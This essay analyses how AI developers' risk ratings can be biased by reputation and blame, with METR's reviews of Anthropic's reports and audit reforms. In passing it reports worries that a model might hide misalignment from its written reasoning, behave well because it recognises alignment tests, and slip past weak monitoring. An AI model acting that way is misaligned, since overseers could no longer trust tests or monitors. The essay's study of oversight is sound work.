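| "Very low" | The model was safe | 46% |
| "Very low" | The model was dangerous | 29% |
| "Very low" | Nothing | 40% |
| "Low" | Anything or nothing | 67% |

A developer loses reputation by correctly publishing "very low" and gains it by wrongly publishing "low". The loss is larger if nobody ever finds out the truth, which is usual for catastrophic risk.

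An honest developer whose evidence supports a "very low" rating is tempted to publish "low" instead, because "very low" looks suspicious. If honest developers do this, "very low" becomes even more suspicious and the temptation grows. Once nobody believes "very low", biased developers stop publishing it too. Morris showed that if future advice matters enough compared with the present decision, the adviser's reports convey no information. A developer might sacrifice accuracy to keep its credibility when a change from "very low" to "low" brings no new duties, since little then depends on the present rating.

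Concern for reputation also has benefits in the model, because it restrains biased advisers and can help decision-makers work out which advisers to trust. Morris found that the overall effect could be good or bad.

The result depends on two assumptions that do not always hold for AI developers. The first is that the adviser cannot prove what her evidence was. If she could, concern for her reputation would encourage her to tell the truth. Developers can do this with their logs and test results, but not with the rating itself.

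The other assumption is that everyone suspects the same bias. Some readers think developers play down danger to please customers, and others that they exaggerate it for publicity. Morris noted that an honest adviser can tell the truth if there are only two reports to choose from and people are equally suspicious of both. But with a longer scale, reports would cluster in the middle. Anthropic's four ratings of "low" in August 2026 fit this pattern, but they would also be expected if all four risks really were low.

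### Reserves, boilerplate and terror alerts

Companies can also exaggerate bad news so that they have good news to report later. Suppose a company expects to lose 10 on unpaid bills but sets aside 25 in a profitable year. It can add the extra 15 back to its profits in a bad year to hide some of the decline. A developer could similarly raise its risk rating further than necessary, then lower it and claim credit for progress on safety. A rating that later comes down may therefore not have been honest.

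The warnings in company filings have a different weakness. US companies tell investors about dozens of risks, many of which apply to almost any business. Adding another is easy, and leaving one out could lead to a lawsuit, so companies tend to keep old warnings and add new ones. Investors learn little from reading much the same list every year.

The US government had a similar problem with the colour-coded terror alert it introduced in 2002. The scale had five levels, from green to red, but the national level never fell below yellow, the middle one. Officials who lowered it shortly before an attack would have faced severe criticism, while leaving it alone was safe. In 2011 the government replaced the system with alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a set date unless officials extend them. The new alerts would do better on two of the tests for hedging, since they give specific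 reasons and expire by default.

### Precaution as a default

Two precautionary classifications from 2025 look more like honest caution than hedging, because both brought real safeguards. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stronger protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on the web, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI applied the associated safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

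Anthropic's decision was also selective, applying the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside it. But *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes Anthropic for publishing many test results and thresholds without explaining what most of the thresholds meant or which tests led to its decision. For an earlier model, Anthropic had said that one biology test was no longer hard enough to rule out danger. It used the same test for the Claude 4 models without mentioning this.

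OpenAI had said earlier in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. By then, its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported. If anything, the blog post suggests that OpenAI was slow to take precautions, the opposite of hedging.

Anthropic later made this kind of precaution routine. Thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that under the 2026 policy, ASL-3 protections should continue to apply to all of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also promised to meet its stricter standard for sabotage reports with every future frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It explained in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not want to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what each model could do.

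A default like this gives readers no information about any particular model. In the example with 100 reports, if a developer raised its rating every time, readers' estimate would stay at 10 per cent. But the main purpose of ASL-3 is to prevent misuse, and the protections can do that whether or not the label is informative. A default also makes it harder for staff to talk themselves into an exemption shortly before a release. Its main drawbacks are that it is expensive and that the filters block legitimate researchers.

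Developers can use a cautious default without losing information if they publish their best estimate separately. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, meeting the stricter reporting standard while still rating the risk "very low but not negligible".

The ASL-3 case also shows that announcing safeguards is not enough to pass the first test for hedging. Anthropic's biological weapons filters had a gap that dated from the month the company introduced them. Anthropic did not know about the gap, so it was not hedging, but anyone who checked only the announcement would have thought the protection was more complete than it was.

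### Two readings of the August rating

Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" for misalignment in August 2026 could have been an honest allowance for uncertainty. Thezvi agreed with the new rating, writing that even if he accepted all of Anthropic's main arguments, he would be uncertain enough about its whole picture of the risk to choose "low". Christoffersen and Diebold's results support this reasoning, because a forecaster who becomes less certain should leave a larger margin when underestimates do more harm than overestimates.

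The higher rating could also have been meant to protect Anthropic from blame for the next incident. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen "low" in "an abundance of caution", a phrase that companies often use when they want to act without admitting that they had to. It published the rating soon after a series of embarrassing incidents, when keeping "very low" would have looked worst. Because it also defended its old arguments, it could point to the raised rating if another incident happened, or say that those arguments had been right if none did.

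The tests for hedging give mixed results. On safeguards, Anthropic described changes to its security and alignment work at the end of August, but it presented them as a response to the incidents, so it would presumably have made them under either rating. It gave a fairly specific reason for raising the rating, namely incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but these do not show how much its uncertainty had grown. They do suggest what might bring the rating down, such as evidence that Anthropic's monitoring now catches misbehaviour that staff have planted.

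In April, Anthropic kept its rating at "very low" even though it judged Claude Mythos Preview riskier than earlier models. A developer that routinely chose the higher rating to be safe would probably have done so then. But the fear of blame was weaker in April, so this is better evidence against a long-standing habit of hedging than against hedging in August.

The most telling detail is Anthropic's statement that its arguments probably still supported "very low". In effect, Anthropic published both its central judgement and its cautious one, so readers lost much less information than if it had published "low" alone. The statement also gives Anthropic little protection from blame, because critics could quote it after another serious incident as proof that the company had not taken its own warning seriously. A developer concerned only with avoiding blame would have done better to leave it out,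 although one about to sell shares might have included it to reassure investors.

Honest caution therefore seems the better explanation, but both motives may have played a part, especially in a decision that divided senior people. Anthropic's next report may help distinguish them. An honest allowance for uncertainty should shrink if Anthropic can show that its methods have improved, whereas a developer protecting its reputation would have little reason to return to "very low" while people still remembered the incidents. If the rating stays at "low", though, the reason may be that Anthropic's models have become more dangerous.

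## Outside review and other ways to change the incentives

Readers of the August report could only guess at Anthropic's motives, because the company had chosen both the evidence and the rating. METR, which has seen more of the evidence than the public, reviewed Anthropic's ratings five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with the rating each time but often found Anthropic's argument weak.

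### METR's five reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the report's unredacted text, samples of test data, interviews with staff and an internal critique by another Anthropic team. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic had removed a few passages from the public version, mostly about how it trains its models, and METR judged the cuts justified. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main concern was that Claude Opus 4 might be misaligned in ways that did not show up in the model's written reasoning.

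Anthropic changed its text after seeing a draft of METR's review. The draft listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Private corrections like these make a developer more willing to invite criticism, but they also keep readers from seeing how weak its first attempt was. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not have stopped a developer from gaming the review.

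In March 2026 METR made the corrections easier to see. It reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and told readers to rely on its review of the earlier one. It read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. METR agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible" but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. The model might have behaved well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was more confident in the rating because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It expected Anthropic to revise the public text, but the rating stayed the same.

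The May 2026 review of the rating for automated research was more critical. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR, which again saw some non-public material, thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. On this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because its own tests, and the absence of public reports of the model automating any important field, supported it.

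Anthropic gave METR a revised version, which did not change the verdict. METR had not asked for a higher risk rating, although Anthropic later raised its rating to "low".

Jurkovic and colleagues based their October 2026 review of the misalignment rating only on the internal August report, and Anthropic did not use its power to veto or redact the review. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes and kept its conclusions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and after reading examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, the rating should rise as the models improve, unless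 the safeguards improve too.

In November METR judged that the risk from automated research was low, but that the doubling of pace meant to serve as an early warning had plausibly occurred. It had much more access than before, including interviews with staff and data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2" but was less definite in its private report. The private report's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement matched the central estimate but made the threshold sound further away than Anthropic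 privately thought it might be.

The extra access seems to have changed the reviewers' minds. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted Congress to subpoena the full report.

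### Whether METR is independent

In September 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not, because bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also argued that METR's staff are too close socially to Anthropic's staff to meet the standards for accountants, and that an organisation of about 35 people cannot keep track of a company of thousands.

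METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, which credit rating agencies face when the issuers they grade pay them. But it accepts a large amount of free model use, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the RAND Corporation, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

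These ties give METR reasons to be lenient but do not show that it was. Its reviews of May and October 2026 contain criticisms that a friendly reviewer could easily have left out. Better evidence for the critics comes from METR itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each withdraw from the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without the public finding out. METR challenged relatively few redactions, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

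METR stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the published report. But if METR needs access more than a developer needs METR, the developer can influence a review without asking for anything. That influence would be strongest on borderline criticisms, which also matter most when a developer is choosing between "very low" and "low".

The terms improved in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's new access and stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Six METR researchers received company laptops and desks. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, according to Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built, and METR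 can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

In the two-rating model, these terms affect when a developer raises its rating. In the basic case, it does so when it puts the chance of an incident above 10 per cent. Suppose a reviewer has an even chance of publicly discrediting an undeserved lower rating, and the developer would lose 8 if that happened. The expected loss of 4 lowers the threshold to about 3.3 per cent. If redactions leave only half of readers convinced, the expected loss is 2 and the threshold is about 6.7 per cent. If the developer can and would veto the review, the threshold returns to 10 per cent.

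Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. She thinks evaluators should concentrate less on delivering verdicts and more on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Developers could then copy one another's safety methods, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate. People could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

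Her last point partly answers Gyges, because readers who can check an evaluator's reasoning don't have to trust that its friendships and funding haven't biased it. But when the November assessment was published six weeks later, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence that Cotra wants rivals to learn from, so that they would not also learn how to go faster. Where evidence is withheld for this reason, readers still have to trust the evaluator.

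### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old system, and the other had several new rules:

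- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

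Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the strongest incentive to cut because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The researchers introduced most of the rules together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

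Nobody can take a second reading of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but some of the reform could still carry over:

| Rule in Gujarat | Use for AI risk ratings | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body picks the reviewer, so developers cannot shop for a lenient one | Few organisations have the skills |
| Central payment | Developers pay into a common fund, which also buys the model access reviewers need | Someone must run the fund |
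| Repeat measurements | A second team checks facts such as whether filters were running | It cannot check the final judgement |
| Pay for accuracy | Reviewers earn more when the second team confirms their facts | They may neglect whatever it does not check |

Suppose a reviewer gains 5 by pleasing a developer and loses 40 if a second team catches it passing a false claim. If the second team checks one factual claim in five, the expected loss is 8, so the reviewer reports the facts honestly. But the reviewer faces no such penalty for judging the overall risk leniently, so if it wanted to please the developer, it would do so there instead.

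A partial remedy would be to give two teams the same evidence and have them rate the risk separately. Wide disagreement would show that the evidence did not settle the question. Agreement would be less informative, since both teams could share assumptions or have friends in common.

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator could act on them. Likewise, a more accurate AI risk rating would make models safer only if someone had to act on it.

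### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. The auditors will give several developers the kind of outside check that Anthropic has had for a year.

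Few details of the terms are public. Anthropic says the pledge is to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could include METR or the two other evaluators it already uses, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start before they have a common standard.

If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system. The effect on incentives will also depend heavily on whether auditors can publish without permission, whether they must disclose redactions, and whether a company that dismisses its auditor has to say why. An auditor that reports only to management could still help the company find mistakes, but would do little to deter it from publishing an undeserved rating.

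### Changing what a revision costs

Other remedies would change how much a developer loses by revising its rating. The simplest is to publish a probability range beside each verbal rating. A developer whose estimate rose from 0.15 to 1.5 per cent could no longer hide the increase by keeping its rating at "low", and one whose estimate slightly crossed a boundary between ratings would face less embarrassment.

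Developers would then probably publish ranges too wide to be wrong. Forecasters have a standard way to discourage this when they can count the outcomes. For a range meant to be right 80 per cent of the time, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Suppose a developer forecasts between 10 and 30 incidents of unauthorised access and 32 occur. Its penalty is 20 + 10 × 2, or 40. A forecast of between 0 and 100 would have a penalty of 100, even though it included the outcome. This method cannot score a range for catastrophe, but it could show whether a developer's ranges for smaller incidents deserve trust.

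A developer could also state in advance what would make it change a rating. METR suggested something similar in 2025, when it asked Anthropic to make clear which evidence was critical to its conclusions. A higher rating would then look less like an admission of error, because the developer would be following its own rule. If the loss from raising the rating fell from 6 to 2 as a result, the developer would raise it once the chance of an incident reached 3.3 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. The rule would also make it harder to put off the decision until the next report.

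But developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, much as auditors in Gujarat reported readings just below the limit. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how much can depend on a figure close to the threshold, even when the developer is honest about its central estimate. Requiring developers to explain any figure near the threshold, say a speedup of 1.7 or more, would help, as would having someone else do the measuring.

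If developers routinely restated old ratings, they would find it easier to admit mistakes. Each report could include a fresh judgement of what the risk was when the previous report came out, as Anthropic's August report did for known chemical and biological weapons. A correction would attract less attention if every developer published several a year, and a developer that never corrected anything would start to look careless or secretive. However, developers might take less trouble over the first version if they knew they could fix it later. METR helps to prevent this by reviewing the original text separately from the corrected one.

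Separating the people who choose the rating from those who sell the models would change what the raters personally stand to lose from bad news. A safety specialist whose bonus depends on a launch date has a reason to find the risk acceptable. Anthropic took a small step in this direction with its 2025 pilot, for which Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, two employees who had not written the report, published an internal review. But the chief executive still helps approve Anthropic's risk reports, and a separate team that held company shares would still lose money if its rating frightened investors.

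A fully separate team might become too cautious, since it would be blamed for a missed danger but not for an unnecessary delay. Credit rating agencies may have issued more false warnings for a similar reason after Congress made them easier to sue. Separate raters would also know less about how staff use the models. If the raters stayed inside the company but the board decided their pay and dismissal, they would be less dependent on managers and less isolated from staff.

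Legislators could also bar anyone from using a good-faith revision as proof that the earlier rating was dishonest. US courts already apply a similar rule to repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. If legal risk accounts for half the loss of 6 from raising a rating, this protection would lower the threshold for an upward revision from 10 to 5 per cent.

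Broader protection could undo that benefit. Suppose the law also shielded developers that had kept the lower rating, reducing their penalty for an incident from 100 to 70. The gap between the two penalties would shrink from 60 to 30, and the threshold would return to 10 per cent. A developer might also wait until a journalist was about to expose a problem, then revise its rating to gain protection. The law could prevent this by covering only revisions made soon after staff first raised the concern, and by leaving developers liable for false statements of fact and for the harm their models cause.
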